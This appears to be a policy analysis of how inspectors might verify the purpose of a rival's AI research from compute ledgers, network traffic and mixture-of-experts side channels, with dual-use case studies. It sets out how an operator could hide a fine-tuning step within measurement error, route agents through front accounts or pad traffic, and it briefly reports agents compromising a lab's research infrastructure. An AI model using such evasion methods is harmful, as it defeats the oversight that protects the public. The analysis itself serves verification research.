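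The specialising step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of material. With a billion tokens it takes

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

or roughly 0.001 per cent of the cluster's total. The whole cluster could do it in less than two minutes, and a single server with eight chips in about a day and a half. At Denain and Wu's rental prices it would cost less than $900. If the inspector could measure the cluster's total to within 2 per cent, more than 1,400 such steps would fit inside the error.

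The operator wouldn't need to hide the step. If the small experiments average 10^21 FLOP each, the ledger contains about 15,000 of them, and the specialising step is less than half the size of a typical one. Even with an exact record of every job, an inspector would have no reason to pick it out. The operator could also copy the finished model to a server in another building and specialise it there.

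A billion tokens may be too few for a serious weapon, since an attack tool might need long practice by reinforcement learning against simulated networks. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learns how to use more compute productively in post-training, the stage after a model's main training. If the specialising step were 10,000 times larger, it would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 14 per cent of the cluster's total, and any competent inspector would notice it. But the defence tool could need just as much practice protecting simulated networks, and the coding product could need just as much solving programming problems. The inspector would then find the same mixture of training and inference in all three ledgers.

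Specialisation can also require no training, because a good general model may need only written instructions and the right software tools. The last entry then disappears from the ledger, and the programs differ only in the text people give the model.

Real programs would have different ledgers, since one laboratory may test more ideas than another or write less efficient code. But two coding companies would differ in these ways too. An inspector could use such differences only if they knew which ones indicate which purposes and trusted that the operator hadn't adjusted its mix of computing work to look innocent.

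### Inference for outside customers

One figure seems more promising than the rest. A coding product needs paying users sooner or later, and a secret weapon doesn't. An inspector could therefore calculate the outside share:

outside share = inference for outside customers ÷ all inference

A network tap at the edge of a data centre, such as the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed, can record customers' requests and the model's answers. The device can sit where the data centre has already decrypted incoming traffic, so that it records the text in readable form before hashing it. But the volume of traffic is a poor guide to the amount of computation. Chatbots usually send an answer one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging for each token. Sending the same answer in one piece would require the same computation but produce far less traffic. Some models also write long passages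 of working that the customer never receives.

Cankaya and colleagues count traffic with the company's other sites as traffic with the outside world, so an employee's research agent in another city could look like a customer. The inspector would need account and billing records to tell them apart. But a determined operator could have its own agents connect through a front company's account. This would take little extra work, because the agents would be doing what the program needed anyway.

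Suppose the inspector overcomes all this and finds a high outside share. The coding product has launched, and in 90 days its cluster does 2 × 10^25 FLOP of inference, 95 per cent of it for paying customers. That is good evidence of an economic use, but the remaining 5 per cent is still 10^24 FLOP. Running the 70-billion-weight model takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so this is enough for the operator's own agents to read and write about 7 trillion tokens. The general model already exists, and turning a copy of it into an attack tool might take only the 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP of the specialising step. The customers' payments could even cover the cost of the general model.

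Some customers may also be military or intelligence agencies. A defence ministry that buys access to a model counts as an outside customer, so its requests raise the outside share just as a software company's do.

A low outside share is at least as hard to interpret. Every product has an outside share of zero until its launch, and so do all three programs in the table. A company may also build a model purely for its own researchers, or hold one back because it is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required staff to run its Astra model in higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's stated reason was security, but a model with such abilities in a restricted facility could easily look like a weapons program to a foreign intelligence service.

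The outside share would be somewhat more useful if tracked over several years. If it stayed near zero while comparable companies released one product after another, it would become less plausible that the program was preparing a product. The inspector would still have to consider basic research, a failing business, defence and attack. A persistently low outside share can weaken the case for an economic purpose, but it barely helps distinguish defence from attack, because a government may want to keep both kinds of tool secret.

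### Sudden shifts

Even an abrupt change in the ledger can have several plausible explanations. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training relied on, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A rival who saw only the fall could have suspected a power failure, sabotage or the transfer of chips to secret work.

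Astra-class experiments continued on a reduced scale until 6 August. OpenAI reports that most of them, measured by chip allocation, were run to test safety and security improvements. They were still reinforcement learning on the same class of model, so an inspector would have labeled them the same way as before, even though their purpose had changed.

In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. An inspector who could measure only the total, to within 2 per cent, might have missed the whole episode. OpenAI concluded that the research organisation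 naturally puts compute to other uses when new restrictions apply.

With the full ledger, the inspector would know that something important changed on 7 August and roughly how many chips it involved. That would be a good reason to ask OpenAI for an explanation, but the ledger alone would not contain one.

Changes over time are also ambiguous. A steady rise in internal inference could reflect the growth of automated research that Chan and colleagues want to track, but producing more synthetic training data would cause the same rise. A sudden increase in small experiments might come from a promising discovery, a delivery of new chips or a change of management.

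The most alarming change would probably be a sudden shift of chips from customers' requests to internal inference. Suppose a cluster moves 40 per cent of its chips this way overnight, during a border crisis. The government may have taken the chips to look for weaknesses in its neighbour's power grid. It may equally be looking for weaknesses to repair in its own grid because it expects an attack. Or the company may have moved its customers to a newer cluster that week. The timing makes the third explanation less likely, but the inspector knows about the crisis from the news rather than the ledger. The inspector cannot use the ledger to distinguish the first two explanations, since the same model could be examining the same kind of control software in both cases.

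## Three meanings of purpose: subject matter, function and intention

An official who asks about the purpose of a rival's AI research could be asking about its subject matter, its function or the intention behind it. Subject matter is the field the research is about, such as virology or network security. Function is what the developers are building the model or tool to do. Intention is what the program's sponsors plan to do with the result. Those plans may be economic, defensive or offensive, so an inspector who knows a program's subject matter and function may still not know whether it is a threat.

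Suppose a laboratory trains a model on the genetic sequences of a virus and on measurements of how well human antibodies attach to each variant. The subject matter is the virus. The model's function is to predict, from the sequence of a new variant, whether that variant would escape the immunity people already have from vaccines or earlier infections. A vaccine maker could use the predictions to decide which variants next year's vaccine should cover, while a weapons program could use them to look for a variant against which its enemy has no protection. Their intentions differ, but the data, the model and the predictions could be identical.

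| Meaning | In the example | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Virus sequences and antibody measurements | The training data, the text going in and out of the model, or a physical trace of either |
| Function | Predicting which variants escape immunity | The model's answers to test cases, and the scoring rule in its training |
| Intention | Vaccines or weapons | Plans, orders, contracts and budgets, and what people do with the predictions |

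The data alone don't establish a model's function. A laboratory could use the same sequences to train a model that recognises the virus in hospital samples, or one that estimates how fast a variant will spread. Testing the model helps, but it may be able to do more than its developers intended. A large general model might predict immune escape fairly well because it was trained on a lot of biology. The scoring rule is better evidence, because it shows which answers the developers rewarded. A small change to this rule can greatly change what a model produces. Researchers once got a drug-design model to propose toxic molecules by rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it.

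Intention is different because it may leave no mark on the computer. The sponsors may disagree with one another or may not have decided yet. If they change their minds after the training ends, even a complete record of the training could not have revealed what they would do. In the virus example, the strongest evidence of intention would probably come later, when somebody took the predictions to a vaccine factory or a weapons laboratory.

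### Topics that leak through encryption

The classifiers that separate training from inference don't identify a topic, but other measurements sometimes can. When a chatbot sends an answer over the internet, encryption hides the words and leaves their length visible:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many chatbots send an answer one token at a time, so an eavesdropper sees the size and arrival time of each token. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

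In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial language models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, then tested them on wordings left out of training.

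McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could have found between 5 and 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms. The estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test, and they advise reading it conservatively.

Operators can reduce the leak. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and more than 99 per cent of an eavesdropper's alarms would have been false even when trying to catch only 5 per cent of the target conversations. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to their messages after the researchers warned them. A laboratory that knew inspectors were relying on message sizes could also pad its messages.

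Teams of agents also leave patterns in encrypted traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning, contract analysis and bug fixing. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. It could only choose among the ten labels it had learned, so it would have given a team working on immune escape one of those labels, perhaps "clinical reasoning" or "research". Accuracy also fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the agents coordinated differently from the teams in the training data.

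An observer may learn more from the websites that agents visit. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that a research agent visits between 70 and 140 web domains to answer one query. Encryption hides the pages but often not the domain names. From the names and the timing of the visits, the researchers recovered over 73 per cent of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. An observer could easily infer the field of an agent that keeps returning to virus databases and immunology journals. The attack fails if the traffic passes through a service that conceals the destinations, and a laboratory could also avoid visits to journal websites by keeping its own copy of the scientific literature.

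### Text that leaks inside the machine

Some leaks come from the model's design. Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer has a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each token. The choice depends on the token and the words around it, so the pattern of active experts carries information about the text.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. They counted how many tokens each expert handled in prompts about different illnesses. Of the 1,664 experts, 353 had clearly different workloads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 did between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer. Related topics were therefore harder, but not impossible, to tell apart.

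For that comparison, the researchers read the experts' workloads directly from the software, but in their attacks they inferred the workloads from hardware traces, such as shared memory use. They report success rates of 99.8 per cent in inferring patients' private inputs in healthcare records and 92.8 per cent in reconstructing the model's responses. The spy's program had to run on the same machine as the model, and most states would not let a foreign inspector get nearly that close.

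Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked how much text someone could recover from the experts' identities alone. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most about 15.1 bits of information, and 24 layers at most

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

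Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 17.6 bits. The layers' choices overlap a lot, so they carry well below 363 bits of information, but that is still more than enough to identify a token. After training on 100 million tokens, the researchers' decoder recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in unfamiliar 32-token passages.

Nuriyev and Kulp started from a complete record of the experts chosen in all 24 layers. They didn't obtain this record with a physical sensor, and they didn't test long documents. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe identified only the class of workload. To recover the text, an inspector would need far more detailed measurements than the probe provides, or the operator's cooperation.

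All these experiments observed trained models in use. Training on virus sequences might leave similar traces, but none tested whether an outsider could identify the data in a training run.

### Why a topic is not an intention

Someone who asks whether money laundering is legal may be a would-be launderer, a law student, or a bank employee whose job is to prevent it. An eavesdropper with a perfect version of the Microsoft classifier would put all three in the same group.

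An observer can get even the field wrong. *SkillWatermark* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who uses a coding tool to write software for diagnosing tumours. Earlier methods of traffic analysis would identify the student as a programmer, because they detect the kind of task but not its medical subject.

Reading the full text would be more useful than knowing the topic. If the sponsors of the virus model had told their agents to look for variants that would disable an enemy's troops, an inspector who found that instruction would have strong evidence of a weapons program. But a cautious sponsor could ask the agents only which variants are most likely to escape immunity, exactly as a vaccine developer would, and discuss the military purpose only with other people. An inspector who read everything and found nothing suspicious would therefore learn much less than one who found the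 instruction.

### A reporting rule that depended on the data

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting rule based on both compute and subject matter. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report to the government on the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a study of how states might misread one another's AI systems, interprets the lower threshold as a recognition that strong abilities in biology are especially risky and that outsiders may struggle to tell necessary research from dangerous work.

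At 40 per cent utilisation, the 10,000-chip example cluster would need more than nine months to reach the general threshold but only about seven hours to reach the biological one. A meter reading of 5 × 10^23 operations falls between the two thresholds, so it couldn't show whether a company had a duty to report. The companies could apply the rule because they knew what was in their own training data, but a foreign inspector with only compute totals could not have done so. A 2 per cent error in the cluster's 90-day total would also have been enough to hide six runs at the biological threshold.

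The inspector would also have needed to know how much of the data was biological. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a general model, and 5 per cent of the training material consists of biological sequences. About 3 × 10^23 operations are then used to train on biological data, which is three times the lower threshold. But the model was not trained mainly on such data, so the general threshold applies and the company does not have to report the model.

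The rule was about subject matter, so a vaccine developer would have had to report on the same terms as anyone else. The order also commissioned a study of both the security risks of using government-held pathogen data to train AI and the ways AI in biology could reduce biological risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

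### Bans that depend on intended use

The treaties against chemical and biological weapons make intention part of the legal definition of what they ban. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly forbids states to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that they can't justify for protective or other peaceful purposes.

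Chlorine shows why the drafters did not simply ban a list of substances. Waterworks use it to make drinking water safe, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Banning it outright would have been absurd, and a list of known poisons would have missed any invented later. Under the criterion, waterworks may use chlorine, but armies may not put it in artillery shells. Similarly, police may use tear gas against a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

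An instrument can identify chlorine but not what its owner plans to do with it. The treaties partly address this problem through their wording on type and quantity. Under the chemical convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, which include the nerve agent sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection. An inspector who found ten tonnes could tell that the state had broken the limit without knowing what the chemicals were for.

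The quantity of sarin is a useful sign of purpose because peaceful users need very little of it. Peaceful uses of compute have no such limit, and a narrow model of one virus could be well within the means of a university department.

In the virus example, the biological convention would allow a laboratory to use the predictions for vaccines but forbid it to use them to develop a weapon. The model itself is neither a biological agent nor a means of delivering one. The convention has no inspection system, so a state that suspected the laboratory would have to look elsewhere for evidence of its intention.

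### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two dimensions to explain why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation when distinguishability is low. A close look is more dangerous for the inspected party if the technology is highly integrated, because it can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

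Long-range rockets changed position on the first dimension. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites, so the Americans could tell them apart from a distance. They stopped asking for inspections in that decade's arms talks.

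Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But the technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this isolation is why states have accepted intrusive inspections, because a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or car industry.

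They expect AI to have the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration. The leaks from mixture-of-experts models illustrate the problem. An inspector with a sensor that could reconstruct the text inside a cluster might learn that the research concerned a virus. The sensor could also expose customers' conversations, unpublished research and perhaps military plans, so no government would readily agree to it.

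### The 2024 ratings against the present

Hickey rates distinguishability separately for each stage in making foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Four of these ratings matter most here.

| Component | Rating in 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | The details are secret, and a finished model fits in small files |
| Data | Low | Most training data are general, though data for fine-tuning reveal more |
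| Compute | Low to medium | The same chips serve many uses, but military equipment often needs durability more than speed |
| Military hardware | High | Outsiders can observe its type, testing and deployment |

The rating for compute now seems to combine an easier problem with a much harder one. Hickey lists four things an observer has to establish: where the chips are, whether they are working on foundation models, whether that work is training or inference, and whether it is civilian or military. In 2024 the suggested evidence for training was heat, water use and power consumption. Sensors can now detect undisguised training fairly well, but they have not made it any easier to tell civilian from military work, for which a rating of "low" would probably be fairer.

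The reason for rating compute above "low" has also weakened. Hickey expected military systems to run mostly on older, sturdier chips, but said military research was a likely exception because it could use ordinary commercial chips. Automated AI research falls under that exception because none of it has to run on a battlefield.

The rating for data has held up better. Fine-tuning data still reveal more about a developer's aims than the huge general datasets used in pretraining, but a developer who adapts a model with written instructions alone leaves no such data to inspect. Narrow scientific models are an exception because their pretraining data can make the field obvious, as a collection of virus sequences does. There seems to be no reason to raise the rating for algorithms.

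Military hardware is still easy to distinguish. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does badly against longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could show that it was guarding against Iran rather than trying to neutralise Russia's missiles. But a program that breaks into power grids needs no missile, ship or launcher, and Hickey acknowledges that observers may not understand the motive for a cyber operation until after the attack. The one high rating therefore helps little with the kind of research that worries governments most.

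Two of the paper's assumptions are out of date. Hickey wrote in 2024 that every company making the most advanced models was American and that armed forces had hardly begun to use them. US officials now worry about Chinese models, and the Shenzhen summit covered military AI. Hickey predicted that distinguishability would fall as models became more general and as civilian progress carried over into military ability. OpenAI's Astra, a general model with possibly critical cyber capabilities, fits this prediction.

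Hickey also argues that observers should ask whether a technology is in civilian or military use before asking whether it is offensive or defensive. A stock of chips is neither offensive nor defensive in itself, and at the research stage there may be no weapon to classify. For a rival's AI program, this would mean first separating economic ends from military ones, and only then trying to separate defence from attack.

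That order is sensible for chips, but it can mislead an inspector who infers an organisation's intentions from its civilian or military status. A defence ministry that used the virus model to develop vaccines for its soldiers would be running a military program with a protective aim, which the biological convention allows. Conversely, from the 1970s the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines.

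## Cases where the same computation serves opposite ends

Biopreparat hid weapons work behind a false description, but the purpose of research can be unclear even when nobody lies about it. Four cases from 2022 to 2026 involve a drug-design model, an audit of web software, a study of encryption and a military raid. For each, suppose an inspector had a perfect meter that could supply the full ledger of jobs described earlier.

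### A drug-design model with its scoring reversed

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the experiment, mentioned earlier, that turned a drug-design model towards toxic molecules. Such a model proposes molecules, predicts their properties and gives each one a score, which guides the next proposals. In a much simplified form, the scoring rule for a medicine might be

score = predicted benefit − predicted toxicity

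so that the search moves away from poisons. Changing the minus sign to a plus, as Urbina and colleagues in effect did, sends the search towards them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, the model then generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers never made any of them. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

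A perfect meter would have recorded a few hours of computation. Adding two numbers takes a chip the same number of operations as subtracting them, so the reversal would not have changed the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the values passing through a chip do affect its energy use, so the reversed search might have drawn slightly more or less power than a normal one. But two searches for different medicines would also differ slightly, so the inspector could not tell what any particular difference meant.

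The search also used little compute. Even if it had kept a server with eight AI chips busy for the full six hours, it would have taken 48 chip-hours. The example cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a 2 per cent measurement error could hide 9,000 such searches.

An inspector who could read the scoring rule would have spotted the reversal at once and known that the search's function was to find toxic molecules. The researchers intended to alert others to the danger, but a weapons laboratory could have used the same rule. The inspector would still have needed to know who was running the search and what they meant to do with the list.

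According to the review, the experiment showed that someone can easily redirect a drug-design model to generate many molecules that are predicted to be toxic. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so whether they are as toxic as predicted is unknown. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce a substance, confirm its effects and find a way to deliver it. Those steps need materials, equipment and trained people, which give inspectors something physical to look for.

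In biology, some of the physical evidence of a research program may be disappearing. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that models can increasingly predict which hosts a dangerous virus could infect and what its mutations would do, questions that once required experiments on animals. A program that needs fewer animal experiments is harder to notice from outside. The paper also gives an example of one model that could serve opposite ends. A model that designs antibodies to bind tightly to an influenza protein could help treat the disease, but someone could misuse it to help a virus bind to the cells it infects, because both tasks involve finding a tight fit between two molecules.

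### An audit that produced an attack

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind about 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 its developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

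However, people had known about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's developers could not agree on a repair because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. They also knew of no way to use the flaw to run an attacker's code on someone else's server, so it seemed less urgent. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, until AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers using AI took two weeks to turn the old flaw into working exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw to break into a system.

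The defenders had built an attack, and it was probably one of the most useful things they did. The developers had lacked proof that an attacker could take over a server. The working exploit gave them that proof and a strong reason to settle their disagreement.

A perfect meter would have recorded bursts of inference while agents read code and proposed attacks, with tests in between. A criminal group looking for the same flaws would have left similar entries. Neither would have needed a large cluster. Suppose a program has a million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, and agents read the whole of it 1,000 times. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the reading would come to

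10^6 × 10 × 1,000 × 1.4 × 10^11 = 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

or less than 0.005 per cent of what the example cluster does in 90 days. Writing and testing exploits would add to this, but the total could grow a hundredfold and still fall within a 2 per cent measurement error.

The auditors differed from a criminal group in that they reported the exploit to PHP's developers, which takes almost no computation. Until the fixes came out, even someone who had read everything the agents wrote would have seen a group secretly holding the means to break into a great many websites. Auditors have good reason to keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, since announcing it earlier helps attackers. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the exploit in September would have needed to know something about the people who held it to reach the right conclusion.

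Publishing the repair could also help attackers, because anyone could then compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and attack sites that had not yet updated. AI models can help with that comparison too.

### Why AI companies consider who is asking

An AI company that runs its own service can usually read what customers ask its models to do, which is far more than a compute meter could record. Yet companies also consider who the customer is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. These facts appear in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between Anthropic and the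 US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

According to the same ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to let the CDC use the model in ways that suited the agency's mission and expertise. Anthropic had evidently decided that a public health agency should get answers that it would not give to everyone.

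As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A request to break into a foreign network could therefore be acceptable from a military customer but not from a commercial one.

Companies consider a user's identity as well as the text of a request, which suggests that the text often isn't enough to reveal the user's intention. If it reliably were, a company could offer the same model to everybody and refuse the harmful requests. A request to find the flaws in a program and prove that they are dangerous could come from its developer or from a thief. The use of identity checks isn't conclusive evidence, because they have other purposes. A company can more easily ban or sue a customer whose name it knows, and a government may want different rules for its own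 agencies. Companies also still screen the content of requests. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene.

Knowing a customer's identity can also fail to reveal their purpose, since a thief can steal an account and a security company can employ someone dishonest. It may add almost nothing for a state inspecting a rival. If a government runs its own model on its own chips, the inspector already knows who the user is, but not whether the government wants to repair the flaws it is looking for or exploit them.

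### Four papers on encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had produced the research. One paper described a new attack, and the other three strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the lattice methods that the attack concerns.

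A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice-based encryption relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy on squared paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use two kinds of lattice. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and generic (unstructured) lattices lack these properties. Two US government standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it in their designs.

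Anthropic's attack exploits the special structure. It would run on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for the best earlier attacks. An attack with slower growth can still take longer at the sizes people use. Suppose, using invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a lattice of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1000.

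| Lattice size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,197 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |

The new attack is far worse at the smallest size and far better at the largest. The real attack is also weak at small sizes. Ryan points out that the standards use rings, the algebraic structures behind these lattices, with fixed sizes of at most 1,024, and the attack becomes worthwhile only at much larger sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations with at least 302 digits. The panel also said in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it expected improvements to the attack soon. It is an open question whether these would reduce the number of operations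 needed to break real systems.

Even a perfect compute meter could not have separated the work on the attack from the work that supported security. Cryptographers test an encryption method by trying to break it, and they trust it more when capable people fail. Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. The panel took the absence of a quantum attack, together with the supporting proofs, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A failed attack can therefore be a defensive result. Researchers starting such a search may not know whether it will produce a working attack or evidence of security, so an inspector could hardly tell from their chip use.

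The successful attack is also useful to defenders. The panel recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly. An intelligence service could use the same paper to decide which encrypted messages are worth storing until someone can decrypt them.

The effort looked defensive because of how Anthropic released the results. It sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later so that others could check them. Rumours spread in the meantime, and by the last weekend people online were speculating that an AI laboratory had found a way to break widely used encryption. A rival government that could perfectly measure the computation on Anthropic's clusters would have had little reason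 to dismiss this speculation, because it would have seen inference on unreleased models whether or not the rumours were true.

An earlier project gives an idea of how small such an entry might be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with a Mythos model and published in July. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a version of AES, a very common cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affected any system in use. According to Willison (2026), the model worked for a total of 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000 at the prices outside developers pay.

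At Denain and Wu's rental prices, $100,000 buys between 33,000 and 67,000 chip-hours, at most about 0.3 per cent of those available on the example cluster in 90 days. The true figure was probably lower, since a company's prices normally cover more than the cost of chips. The November research may have taken much more. According to Willison, the main human interventions in the July work were to encourage the model not to give up and to find something worth publishing. Those interventions are better evidence of what the researchers wanted than the record of 60 hours of computation.

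### Claude and the raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States to face drug charges. Six weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. The report, which Fox News (2026) repeated, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the claim.

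Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what the model had done. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation, and the Department of War declined to comment. Fox News later noted that neither had confirmed the report.

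The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic did afterwards. A senior administration official told Axios that the company had asked whether its software was part of the raid, which suggested that it might disapprove. A War Department official told Fox News that an Anthropic executive had put the question to an executive at Palantir, who was alarmed and informed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. The August court ruling mentions an executive's comment to a software supplier about an unnamed operation. The government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about the model's abilities, the morality of the operation or something else. Nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection.

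If the executive did ask, the company presumably didn't already know, but accounts of how much Anthropic could see also conflict. In February a source familiar with the matter told Fox News that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified usage and was confident that all of it followed the company's policies. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no way to shut them down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and cannot see its prompts. The government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them.

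The court record is the stronger evidence, since the government had strong reason to challenge it and the February source was anonymous. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. "Visibility" could have meant reports from partners such as Palantir, which Anthropic might have received even without direct access. But each account suited Anthropic when it appeared. In February the company needed to reassure people that nobody was misusing its model, and by April it needed to show that it could not interfere with military operations.

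The wider dispute is also unresolved. The California court ruled for Anthropic, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel government decision to classify the company as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer can influence a model during training without being able to see how a customer later uses it.

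Even the rules that applied to the raid were unclear to outsiders. Fox News reported that Anthropic's guidelines prohibited using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. Gioino (2026), in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*, wrote that direct involvement in gunfire would probably have broken the company's terms. By the court's account, the military policy had narrower prohibitions. It allowed some intelligence work and cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A journalist who judged the raid by the public policy could therefore have seen a violation where the contract allowed the use.

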